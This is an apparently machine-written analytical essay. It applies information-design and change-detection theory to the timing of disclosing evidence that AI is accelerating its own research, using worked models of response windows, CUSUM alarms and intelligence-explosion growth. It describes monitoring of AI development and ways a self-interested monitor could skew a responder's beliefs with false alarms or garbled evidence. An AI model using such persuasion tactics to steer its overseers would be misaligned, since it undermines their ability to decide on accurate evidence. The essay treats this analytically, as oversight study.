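# Dynamic information design and the delayed disclosure of evidence of AI acceleration

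## The decision a monitor faces

Dynamic information design is a branch of economic theory that studies the release of evidence over time. One party controls what another learns and when, and the other decides how and when to act. The standard examples are a company informing its investors, an employer informing its staff and a prosecutor addressing a jury. An organisation that monitors AI development faces a similar problem if it obtains evidence that AI systems are speeding up their own improvement, because it must decide when to tell the people who could respond.

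Suppose that an independent evaluator has access to an AI company's internal records. It tracks the share of the company's research that AI systems lead, meaning that they complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. The share was below 1 percent in February and is 26 percent in August. The evaluator could publish today. It could wait a month to see whether the next reading agrees, or save the number for its quarterly report. It could also release the finding in parts, starting with the fact that the share has risen and adding the size and likely cause later. The evaluator is imaginary, but the numbers are real: Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published them about its own research in September 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

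The monitor is whoever holds evidence of AI acceleration and chooses when to release it. It can be a laboratory reporting on itself, an independent evaluator or a government institute. The responder is whoever can act on the evidence, such as a government, a regulator or a group of developers. The monitor holds a finding when it could release it but keeps it unpublished for a time. It batches findings when it releases them together on scheduled dates. Under gradual release, it releases the evidence in parts.

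### Self-accelerating progress and its indicators

AI progress is self-accelerating if it speeds up because AI does more of the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic version, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less.

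Whether the loop gains speed depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software and E for effective research labour, and assume that quality grows as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures the returns to extra labour and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality A, and the growth rate of A is a constant times A^(λ−β). That rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and if r is exactly 1, it stays constant.

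Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. These estimates are uncertain because the 90 percent interval extends below 1 in two of the three subfields, and because the data come from years in which computing power grew alongside research effort, which could make the estimates too high. They also describe full automation, which does not yet exist. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

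A monitor that wants to report acceleration therefore has to show that the pace has risen and that AI is the reason. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models for several laboratories, examined both points inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI accounted for much of the change. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

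METR said it could confidently rule out growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the speed-up. That matters because Todd had suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain an earlier jump in test results. But the speed-up may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, the latest rate would look too high.

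No single metric can support both claims. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that a company or an outside body could track, and recommends reading them in combination, for reasons that six of them illustrate.

| Indicator | What a change could suggest | What else could explain it | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher AI scores on AI research tasks | AI could take over more research | Test material leaked into training data | Low |
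| Less compute needed for a given level of performance | Progress is faster | Better data or larger training runs | Low to moderate |
| Larger productivity gains in staff surveys | AI is helping researchers more | Novelty, or changed expectations | Low |
| More staff time spent directing and checking AI | AI does more of the primary work | New company priorities | Low to moderate |
| More compute devoted to AI agents inside the company | AI does more of the research | Market conditions or investor demands | High |
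| A higher share of research spending on compute | AI is replacing labour | Larger training runs or dearer chips | Moderate |

Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to how much of it is automated. A company could automate almost all of its research and gain little speed because one human task, such as setting the research direction, holds up everything else. Automating that last task could speed up progress greatly while barely changing the metrics. So the evaluator in the example cannot treat a rise from 1 to 26 percent as a measure of acceleration, and a later rise from 95 to 97 percent could matter more. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic concedes that the field has no standard method for such an index and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk.

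Even with a reliable productivity figure, people can disagree about how much it speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the fourfold gain it observed. If productivity means how fast staff work, that implies roughly a fortyfold speed-up. The article's author guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. A fourfold gain could therefore be a small step towards doubled progress or most of the way there, depending on which estimate is right.

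### Who holds the data

The companies hold most of this evidence. They use new systems internally before releasing them, so a large part of AI research could become automated without outsiders seeing any sign of it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that public knowledge depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR's finding illustrates the gap between public and internal evidence. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step at Anthropic's Mythos model. The case for acceleration became much harder to dismiss once the unreleased models were included.

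Companies also have reasons to withhold this evidence. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains is how much AI is accelerating AI research. They think the leading laboratories are best placed to track this, but expect each to hesitate to share its figures unilaterally because of competition and possible regulation. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on metrics, add that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and recommend that third parties check the numbers.

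When a company gives an outside evaluator access but can redact its report, the two share the monitor's decision. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement about such an arrangement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company gave METR test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, and left METR free to reach its own conclusions. Anthropic then redacted a large part of the report, which McCandlish accepted makes METR's work harder to check.

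### Belief and persuasion at a single moment

In the economic models, evidence affects the responder's actions by changing her belief, which here is the probability she assigns to self-accelerating progress being under way. She acts when that belief reaches her action threshold. Governments rarely state such a number, though some proposals come close. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer-timeline assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research.

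Suppose, for illustration, that the responder starts with a belief of 0.2 that acceleration is real and has an action threshold of 0.5. How much a new finding changes her belief depends on how much likelier the finding is if acceleration is real than if it is not. A belief of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. A finding that is four times likelier under acceleration raises the odds to 1 to 1, which is a belief of 0.5.

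A monitor can choose when the responder's belief that acceleration is real changes and how widely her possible later beliefs spread, but it cannot change their average. Before she sees a report, the average of the beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by their probabilities, equals the belief she holds now. This is because the chance that acceleration is real is the sum, over every possible report, of the chance of that report times the chance of acceleration given that report. If she expected next month's report to raise her belief on average, she would already have grounds to raise it today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

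It can still influence what the responder does. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) builds on a 2011 model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In that model, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the jury wants the correct verdict. The prosecutor chooses what kind of evidence the investigation will produce, and the jury knows his choice. His best investigation leaves the jury either certain of innocence or just convinced enough to convict.

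Now put a monitor in the prosecutor's place and suppose that it wants the responder to act whether or not acceleration is real. It sets up an alarm that always sounds if acceleration is real and sounds a quarter of the time if it is not. The results are:

- The alarm sounds with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.
- If it sounds, the responder's belief is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and she acts.
- If it stays silent, her belief falls to 0, and she does not act.

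The average belief is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, as the rule requires. With full disclosure she would act only 20 percent of the time, so the false alarms double the chance that she acts as the monitor wants. No other design could do better, because beliefs that average 0.2 can reach 0.5 or more with a probability of at most 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

The responder gains nothing from this alarm if she cares only about making the right decision, even though its stated error rate is accurate. She would be right 80 percent of the time if she never acted. With the alarm, she is right half the time when it sounds and always when it is silent, which also averages 80 percent. Full disclosure would make her right every time.

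The example also depends on commitment, the monitor's ability to bind itself in advance to a disclosure rule. Once the data show no acceleration, a monitor that wants action would prefer to sound the alarm every time rather than a quarter of the time. A responder who expects this learns nothing from the alarm, so her belief stays at 0.2 and she never acts. The monitor does better if it can commit to the rule, for instance by letting an auditor apply it.

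### What time adds

When an alarm sounds only once, the responder decides immediately. A real monitor will know more next month, and the responder can choose to wait for that information. Koh and colleagues study a general version of this situation, in which the responder picks one moment to act and cannot reverse the action. Waiting never raises the payoff she can get from a given belief, so she waits only if she expects to learn something useful.

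If U(μ, t) is the best payoff she can expect when she stops at time t with belief μ, and τ is the time at which the monitor's plan would have her stop, then a plan that keeps her waiting at time t must satisfy

E[U(μ_τ, τ) | τ > t] ≥ U(E[μ_τ | τ > t], t)

The left side is her expected payoff from waiting for further information, and the right side is her payoff from acting now on the average of the beliefs she might later reach.

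To apply the condition to AI monitoring, suppose the responder's belief is 0.5, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. A second reading, due in a month, will settle the question. If she decides today, she expects 0.5. If she waits, she expects 1 minus the loss from a month's delay, which includes any reduction in the time left for a response to work. She should wait if that loss is below 0.5, but only if she believes that the reading will come. A monitor can therefore persuade her to wait by promising later information.

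Promises bring back the problem of commitment, because the monitor may no longer want to deliver after the responder has waited. Koh and colleagues prove that in their model the monitor need not be worse off for this. For any preferences of the two sides, some optimal plan remains optimal for the monitor at every later date, so the monitor needs to commit itself only from one instant to the next. Under this plan, the monitor tells the responder more as she waits. It cannot take that information back, and what she already knows makes acting on her own more attractive, so the monitor has to keep offering her something worth waiting for.

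The theorem fits AI monitoring imperfectly. In the model, the truth is fixed from the start, but acceleration could begin while the monitor is deliberating. The sender in the model can also design any investigation, while an outside evaluator works with the records that a company agrees to share. And each signal must still follow the stated rule, the commitment that the monitor with the false alarms found hardest to keep.

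### The benchmark of immediate release

Earlier information never hurts a single responder who shares the monitor's goals and reasons well. If she receives a finding today instead of next quarter, she can still wait until then to act on it, but she can also act sooner, prepare a response or order a check of the data. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that a decision-maker does at least as well with more informative evidence as with less, whatever her goals. Since the monitor shares the responder's goals, it has no reason to delay disclosing the finding to her.

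This result is about rational choice in general, and applying it to AI monitors is an inference. Still, anyone who argues for delaying the disclosure of evidence of acceleration has to identify which assumption of the benchmark fails.

Weak evidence alone does not justify departing from the benchmark, although unconfirmed data are the most obvious candidate for an exception. A responder who reasons well gives a provisional finding less weight and waits for more evidence if waiting is worthwhile. Early release does harm if she takes the first reading at face value, or if a retraction would make her ignore the monitor's next warning. METR published its estimate with caveats and a record of disagreement within its team, which is roughly how a monitor should handle uncertain results under the benchmark.

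The monitor and its audience may also have different aims. A company that reports on itself may fear regulation or investors' reactions, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared. Published findings also reach competitors as well as governments. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the exact causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold the causes but a much weaker reason to delay the news that a speed-up has occurred, and Anthropic did allow METR to publish that news.

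With several responders, each may prefer to let the others do the work of learning. If a monitor publishes everything it finds, a developer has less reason to measure its own automation, and a government may wait to see how another government's response turns out. Sarma and colleagues describe laboratories as reluctant to be the first to share their figures, which makes such incentives plausible in the industry but doesn't show that holding back evidence would improve them.

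The people who receive a monitor's findings may also have too little time to review them all. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week for further automated review, and that about 50 reach a human. A ministry that received every monthly fluctuation in every indicator would also need to filter them, and could miss an important finding in the process. This is a reason to select findings or publish them on a schedule, but the intervals have to be short. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

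## Estimating what a delay costs

Quarterly reports are frequent enough if governments have years to respond to self-accelerating AI, but far too slow if they have weeks. A monitor considering whether to delay disclosing a finding therefore needs to estimate how fast the chance to respond is disappearing. A simple probability model can use that estimate to calculate how much harm a delay would do. The model is an illustration, not a published result about AI, and a monitor would have to replace the inputs with its own estimates.

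### The response window

The response window is the time during which a response would still work. It might close when AI systems outgrow the existing safeguards, when competitors copy the methods behind the speed-up, or when so much research runs without people that nobody can check it. The response lag is the time from the responder's decision to the response taking effect, such as the weeks a regulator needs to place inspectors in a company. Suppose the monitor holds its finding for d months, the lag is L months, and the window stays open for W months after the monitor obtains the finding. The response works only if

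d + L < W

If everyone knows that the window lasts six months and the response takes three, the monitor can hold the evidence for less than three months without doing any harm, and could use that time to check its data. With a longer hold, the response would finish after the window closes and its whole benefit would be lost.

Much of that spare time can disappear if the length of the window is uncertain. Suppose the window is either 3.5 or 8.5 months, with equal probability. The average is still six months, so a monitor that plans around the average expects to have three months to spare, but half of the time it has only two weeks. A one-month hold then halves the response's expected value.

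A monitor that has no particular closing date in mind could assume a constant hazard rate h. This is the chance per month that the window closes, given that it is still open. The window is still open after t months with probability exp(−ht), and its average length is 1/h months. The response arrives in time with probability exp(−hL) if the monitor publishes at once, and with probability exp(−h(d + L)) if it holds the finding first. The share of the response's value that the hold destroys is therefore

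1 − exp(−hd)

The response lag cancels out, so the monitor can estimate this share without knowing how slowly the responder moves.

| Average window | Loss from a two-week hold | Loss from a one-month hold | Loss from a three-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15% | 28% | 63% |
| 12 months | 4% | 8% | 22% |
| 36 months | 1% | 3% | 8% |

The lag still affects the total. With a lag of three months, an immediate warning leads to a timely response 78 percent of the time if the window averages 12 months, and 37 percent of the time if it averages three. If the window averages one month, the chance is only 5 percent, so a hold can lower it by at most five percentage points. Cutting the lag to one month would then help far more than avoiding the hold, because it would raise the chance to 37 percent.

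The monitor may not know the hazard rate either. Suppose it gives equal odds to an average window of 12 months and an average window of three months, and the lag is again three months. Averaged over both cases, the chance of a timely response is 57 percent without a hold and 49 percent after a one-month hold, a relative loss of about 15 percent. If the monitor had instead used the mean of the two windows, 7.5 months, it would have estimated the loss at 12 percent.

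The hazard may also change over time. If the monitor is unsure which rate applies, six months with the window still open is evidence for the lower one. But if AI progress is speeding up, each month may bring a larger advance than the last. The hazard would then rise, and a one-month hold would do more harm late in the process than early on.

### Preparing before the evidence is conclusive

The responder can act on a provisional finding, ignore it, or prepare to act. Suppose she currently gives acceleration a probability of 0.4. In a month, a second reading will raise her belief to 0.8 with probability 3/7 or lower it to 0.1 with probability 4/7. These average 0.4 because her expected future belief must equal her current one.

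A correct and timely response is worth 100, a correct but late one is worth 0, and a response to acceleration that is not happening is worth −100. The response takes three months from the decision, or two if preparation began at month zero. Preparation might mean drafting an order or agreeing with a company on how inspectors would work.

If the monitor holds the finding for the month, the responder decides at month one and the response takes effect at month four. With an average window of 12 months, the window is still open then with probability 0.717. She acts only if her belief has risen to 0.8, so the expected value is

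3/7 × (0.8 × 100 × 0.717 − 0.2 × 100) ≈ 16.0

If the monitor releases the finding now and she prepares, she still decides at month one, but the response takes effect at month three. The probability that the window is still open then is 0.779, and the value rises to 18.1. If the window lasts three months on average, the values are smaller and the gap is larger.

| Plan | Value with a 12-month average window | Value with a 3-month average window |
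|---|---|---|
| Release now, and she responds at once | −28.8 | −45.3 |
| Hold for a month, then she decides | 16.0 | 0.5 |
| Release now, she prepares, then decides | 18.1 | 4.0 |

Responding at once is the worst plan because the evidence is too weak at month zero. If she prepares first, she can wait for the second reading before deciding, and a response would still take effect at month three, the same as if she had responded at once.

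The values leave out the cost of preparing, which she incurs even if the second reading shows that no response is needed. Early release is worth more than holding if that cost is below 2.1 with the 12-month window, or below 3.6 with the three-month window. If the cost is higher, she can decline to prepare, so early release does no harm. This is consistent with the benchmark of immediate release, in which an extra option cannot hurt a responder who reasons well.

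The comparison changes if the responder might panic and respond at once, on the first finding alone. With the 12-month window, holding becomes the better plan once the chance of this exceeds about 4.5 percent, even if preparation is free. With the three-month window, the limit is about 7 percent. These limits are low because a premature response loses much more than preparation gains. A monitor that releases early therefore has good reason to describe the finding as grounds for preparing and to say when the next reading is due.

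Longer holds can also make good evidence useless. If the responder thinks there is a 0.8 probability that acceleration is real, acting is worthwhile only if the response has at least a 25 percent chance of being in time. With the three-month average window and no preparation, that chance falls below 25 percent after a hold of about five weeks. She would then be right to do nothing, even though she is still fairly sure that acceleration is under way. With the 12-month window, the hold would have to last more than 13 months for the chance to fall that low.

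The example assumes that one month of preparation saves one month of lag, which would not hold for every response. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and argue that governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence emerges. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend contingency plans with explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Early release matters most when the responder has not yet prepared. If the responder in the example already had a contingency plan and could respond two months after deciding to, whenever that was, holding the finding for a month would also give 18.1.

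### How fast progress could become

The length of the window depends partly on how fast AI could advance. Chan and colleagues estimated how long progress would take to become ten times faster once AI does all AI research. Averaging the parameters behind the three estimates of r, the returns to research effort, gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A makes progress about 1.31 times faster, so a tenfold speedup takes about 8.5 doublings.

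For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. Since each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, nine of them take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks, so ten months' worth would occur during a 30-day hold.

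Most of the speed-up comes near the end. By the same arithmetic, the pace is only about 2.25 times today's after ten and a half months, but within another seven months it passes ten times today's. The first two years' worth of progress takes about 14 months, and the next two years' worth takes about three. A monitor's reporting interval that was harmless at the start could be much too long after a year and a half.

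Suppose the response window closes when AI reaches a capability that is one year away at today's pace. At ten times that pace, the window would last about five weeks, so a response with a three-month lag would fail even without a hold on disclosure. A window that closes for another reason, such as competitors copying a method, might not shrink in proportion.

The 17 months begin only once automation is complete. Chan and colleagues think full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously, and cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Their calculation also holds r constant and leaves out limits on computing power and data.

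The value of r is very uncertain, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three subfields. The underlying study measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which is a rough proxy. It also measured progress by how efficiently models could be trained, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the models run. Nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns under the two measures. Economists have tested equations of this type on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than an intelligence explosion.

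Other omissions can make the calculation understate the acceleration. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and the calculation treats better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, gains in capability would speed up research more than calculated.

Chan and colleagues also discuss bottlenecks that could slow the process even if r is above 1:

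- **Computing power:** Researchers test ideas by running experiments. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.
- **Data:** The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. AI can generate and check its own training material in mathematics and coding, but a field such as biology may depend on slow laboratory work.
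- **Tasks that resist automation:** In one theoretical model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes these tasks. Researchers lack data on which tasks will prove hard and how much they will hold up.
- **Slow processes:** A training run can take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how far that can go.

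*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Whichever improves more slowly determines the speed of progress, so an explosion needs both to improve quickly. A monitor that saw AI take over more tasks would also have to check how much computing power each task consumes.

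### Evidence for slower progress

The feedback loop may not yet be strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

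(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that developers can get from a given amount of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, which puts the return to research at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI tests, and estimate the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5. The remaining elasticity, the response of research productivity to capability, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

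The best available evidence suggests a gain below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers people's own work, and labour is only one input to research.

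But the 9 percent is an average over a period when the effect was probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold also depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to ten times a year, and they use three in their calculation. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent, below the current estimate of 9 percent. At 2.5 times a year, an estimate for the initial training of the largest models, the threshold would rise to about 18 percent. It would also rise if research effort has grown faster than they assume.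 The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and a monitor should not treat the gap between 9 and 15 percent as a safety margin.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power needed for that process to almost nothing, total efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also expect AI to improve first at narrow tasks with easily checked results, such as optimising code, and perhaps much later at the broad skills that matter to the wider economy. A monitor could then see rapid acceleration inside a laboratory while the response window for many outside risks stayed open. Risks that depend on coding skill, such as cyberattacks,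 could still arrive early.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave an 8 percent chance. These forecasts predate the evidence of 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. His prediction concerns a different event, since a system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

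Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies another possible limit. Each improvement has to go round the feedback loop before it can speed up the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the rounds took two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years, and capability could grow without limit within those years. But if no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any period, so capability stays finite however much each round adds.

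The equation behind the 17-month estimate has no such minimum. Each doubling takes less time than the last, so the equation predicts infinite progress after about 19 months, two months after reaching the tenfold pace. The ninth doubling takes about 15 days, far less than a training run takes today. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down in the limit. Ord's argument suggests that it could fail sooner, unless companies can make large improvements without long training runs.

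Ord considers a more gradual path plausible. As AI takes over research, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth stays exponential at a faster, constant rate until capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. For example, if each generation multiplies capability by the same factor and takes six months today, a minimum of one month would cap the growth rate at six times today's.

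A speed-up of that size could still leave little time to respond. Ord points out that research running steadily at ten times its human pace would produce a decade of progress every year, which would bring many of the dangers of an explosion even though the pace would not be accelerating. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but the time available to respond could still be shorter than the time a government needs.

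Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless the observer makes strong assumptions about how growth will continue. For example, growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent in successive months is faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite if the pattern continues. A monitor that withholds its finding until it knows which type of growth is under way could wait indefinitely. It could instead report the current pace and generation time, which Ord suggests governments might require leading laboratories to disclose.

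A monitor can use several scenarios at once. Suppose it assigns a 10 percent chance to a window averaging three months and a 90 percent chance to one averaging 36 months, again with a three-month response lag. A one-month hold reduces the response's value by 3.8 percent, compared with 2.7 percent if the longer window were certain. With these weights, the fast scenario does not account for most of the loss from a short hold, and a good enough reason for waiting could outweigh that loss. A three-month hold would reduce the response's value by about 10 percent.

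### Whether to publish everything when time is costly

A monitor can also garble its evidence, which is economists' term for releasing it with some of the detail removed. It might report a range instead of a number, or say nothing until it can announce a verdict. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, study whether garbling helps a sender who loses something by delaying. They have drug approvals, loans and jury verdicts in mind, so applying their result to AI monitoring is an inference.

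In the model, one of two states is true, and evidence about it arrives as a continuous, noisy stream. Before watching the stream, the sender commits to a rule for what to pass on to the receiver and when to stop. When he stops, the receiver acts on the belief she has reached. The sender's total cost of delay rises over time and is convex, meaning that each extra week costs at least as much as the week before.

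Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that, under further conditions on what the sender knows and how fast he can release evidence, the sender can do no better than to pass on everything as it arrives and choose only when to stop. They focus on a sender who wants the receiver to take one particular action, but the theorem covers any bounded payoff that depends on her final belief, so it also applies to a monitor that just wants her to decide correctly.

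The first step of the proof shows how long it takes to move someone's belief. Write p₀ for the receiver's initial belief, p_τ for her belief at the stopping time τ, and κ for the signal-to-noise ratio of the evidence. Any disclosure rule must satisfy

E[τ] ≥ (2/κ²) × (E[Ψ(p_τ)] − Ψ(p₀)), where Ψ(p) = (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Full disclosure achieves this minimum. In the worked example, the responder's belief moves from 0.4 to either 0.8 or 0.1, and the formula gives a minimum average time of 2.56/κ² months. If κ is 1.6, that is one month. If the monitor adds enough noise to halve κ, the minimum rises to four months.

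When the cost of delay is convex, the spread of possible delays matters as well as the average, because an unusually long delay adds more to the cost than an unusually short one subtracts. Urgun and Whitmeyer therefore use a stopping rule that sets a cutoff date in advance for each level of belief, and the sender stops when the receiver's belief is at a level whose date has passed. Among fully transparent rules that lead to the same final beliefs, this one has the least spread in stopping times.

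The theorem requires that the sender knows nothing about the state beyond the evidence that has arrived. It also requires that the receiver never learns faster than she would under full disclosure, a condition that Urgun and Whitmeyer call clock domination. The sender may stay silent and then release everything he has stored, because that only lets the receiver catch up, but he may not send a summary that moves her belief faster than the underlying evidence could have.

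Their counterexample shows why this restriction matters. The two states start out equally likely, and the receiver acts if her belief reaches a threshold just below 2/3. The sender stays silent until a fixed date, keeps only the fact of whether the evidence so far favours his preferred state, and then communicates it very quickly. Half the time the evidence does favour that state, and the message raises the receiver's belief to about 2/3.

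Under full disclosure, the responder's belief would have reached the threshold by that date less than half the time. The verdict persuades her more often because it combines strong evidence with weak evidence that would not have persuaded her on its own. If delay does no harm until shortly after that date and a great deal of harm from then on, silence followed by a verdict is better than full disclosure. A monitor that wanted action regardless of the truth could gain from this tactic, but the responder would have learned more from the full record.

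The response-window model does not fully meet the theorem's conditions. Under a constant hazard rate with an average window of 12 months, the first month of delay removes 8.0 percent of the response's original value and the second removes 7.4 percent. Because each additional month removes slightly less, the loss is not convex. For short delays, the loss per week is nearly constant, so the expected loss depends mainly on the average delay, which full disclosure minimizes. However, the sender in the theorem loses from delay whichever state is true, while a missed response window does harm only if acceleration is real.

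A bigger difference is that a government can usually act before the monitor has finished reporting. Urgun and Whitmeyer extend their result to a receiver who chooses when to act and bears a constant cost of waiting. The extension requires a stricter condition, that the sender not release stored evidence faster than it could have arrived. For every equilibrium that meets this condition, they construct a version with full disclosure that leaves neither side worse off. A monitor that collects data for a month and publishes it all in one document breaks the condition, so the extension does not cover an ordinary hold followed by full release.

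## Holding a finding until it is confirmed

The most obvious reason to hold a finding is that the data are noisy. A fast month may be a fluke, and a monitor that announces it may have to retract the announcement. Waiting for more readings makes such mistakes rarer but delays the news of a real change. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s under the name quickest change detection, at first for uses such as quality control in factories. Applying their results to AI acceleration is an inference.

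### Detecting a change in a noisy series

An observer watches a series of readings that follows one pattern until an unknown date and a different pattern afterwards, and decides after each reading whether to raise an alarm. The alarm is false if it comes before the change, and otherwise it comes with some delay. The observer can't minimise both false alarms and delay. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, a higher alarm threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer average delay.

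The best-known rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The observer keeps a running score S that starts at zero. For each reading, she works out the likelihood ratio L, which is how much likelier the reading is after the change than before it, and adds its logarithm to the score:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln Lₙ)

The score never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset later evidence of a change. The observer raises the alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

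Suppose a monitor measures the pace of AI progress every month, in standard deviations above the old average, to detect a rise of one standard deviation. If the data follow a normal distribution, a reading of x adds x − 0.5 to a running score that cannot fall below zero. Readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 1.6, 0.4 and 1.8 produce scores of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.3, 2.2 and 3.5. With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds in the seventh month. No single reading is remarkable, since a reading of 1.8 or more would occur by chance about once every 28 months.

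*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that no rule gives the shortest average delay for every possible date of change. In 1971, Lorden therefore compared rules by their average delay in the worst case, among rules with the same minimum average time between false alarms. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible result when false alarms are rare. Its average delay is then about

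ln(average time between false alarms) / I

where I is the information per observation, meaning the average amount that each reading adds to the score after the change. For normal data, I is half the squared shift in standard deviations. A shift of one gives 0.5, and a shift of two gives 2.

A monitor that accepts one false alarm in ten years (120 months) would need about 4.79 / 0.5 = 9.6 months to detect the smaller shift. The table also shows the share of a response's value that this delay would destroy under the response-window formula, assuming the window starts when the pace changes and nobody responds before the alarm.

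| Shift in standard deviations | Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Loss with a 12-month average window | Loss with a 3-month average window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 9.6 months | 55% | 96% |
| 1 | 1 year | 5.0 months | 34% | 81% |
| 2 | 10 years | 2.4 months | 18% | 55% |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.2 months | 10% | 34% |

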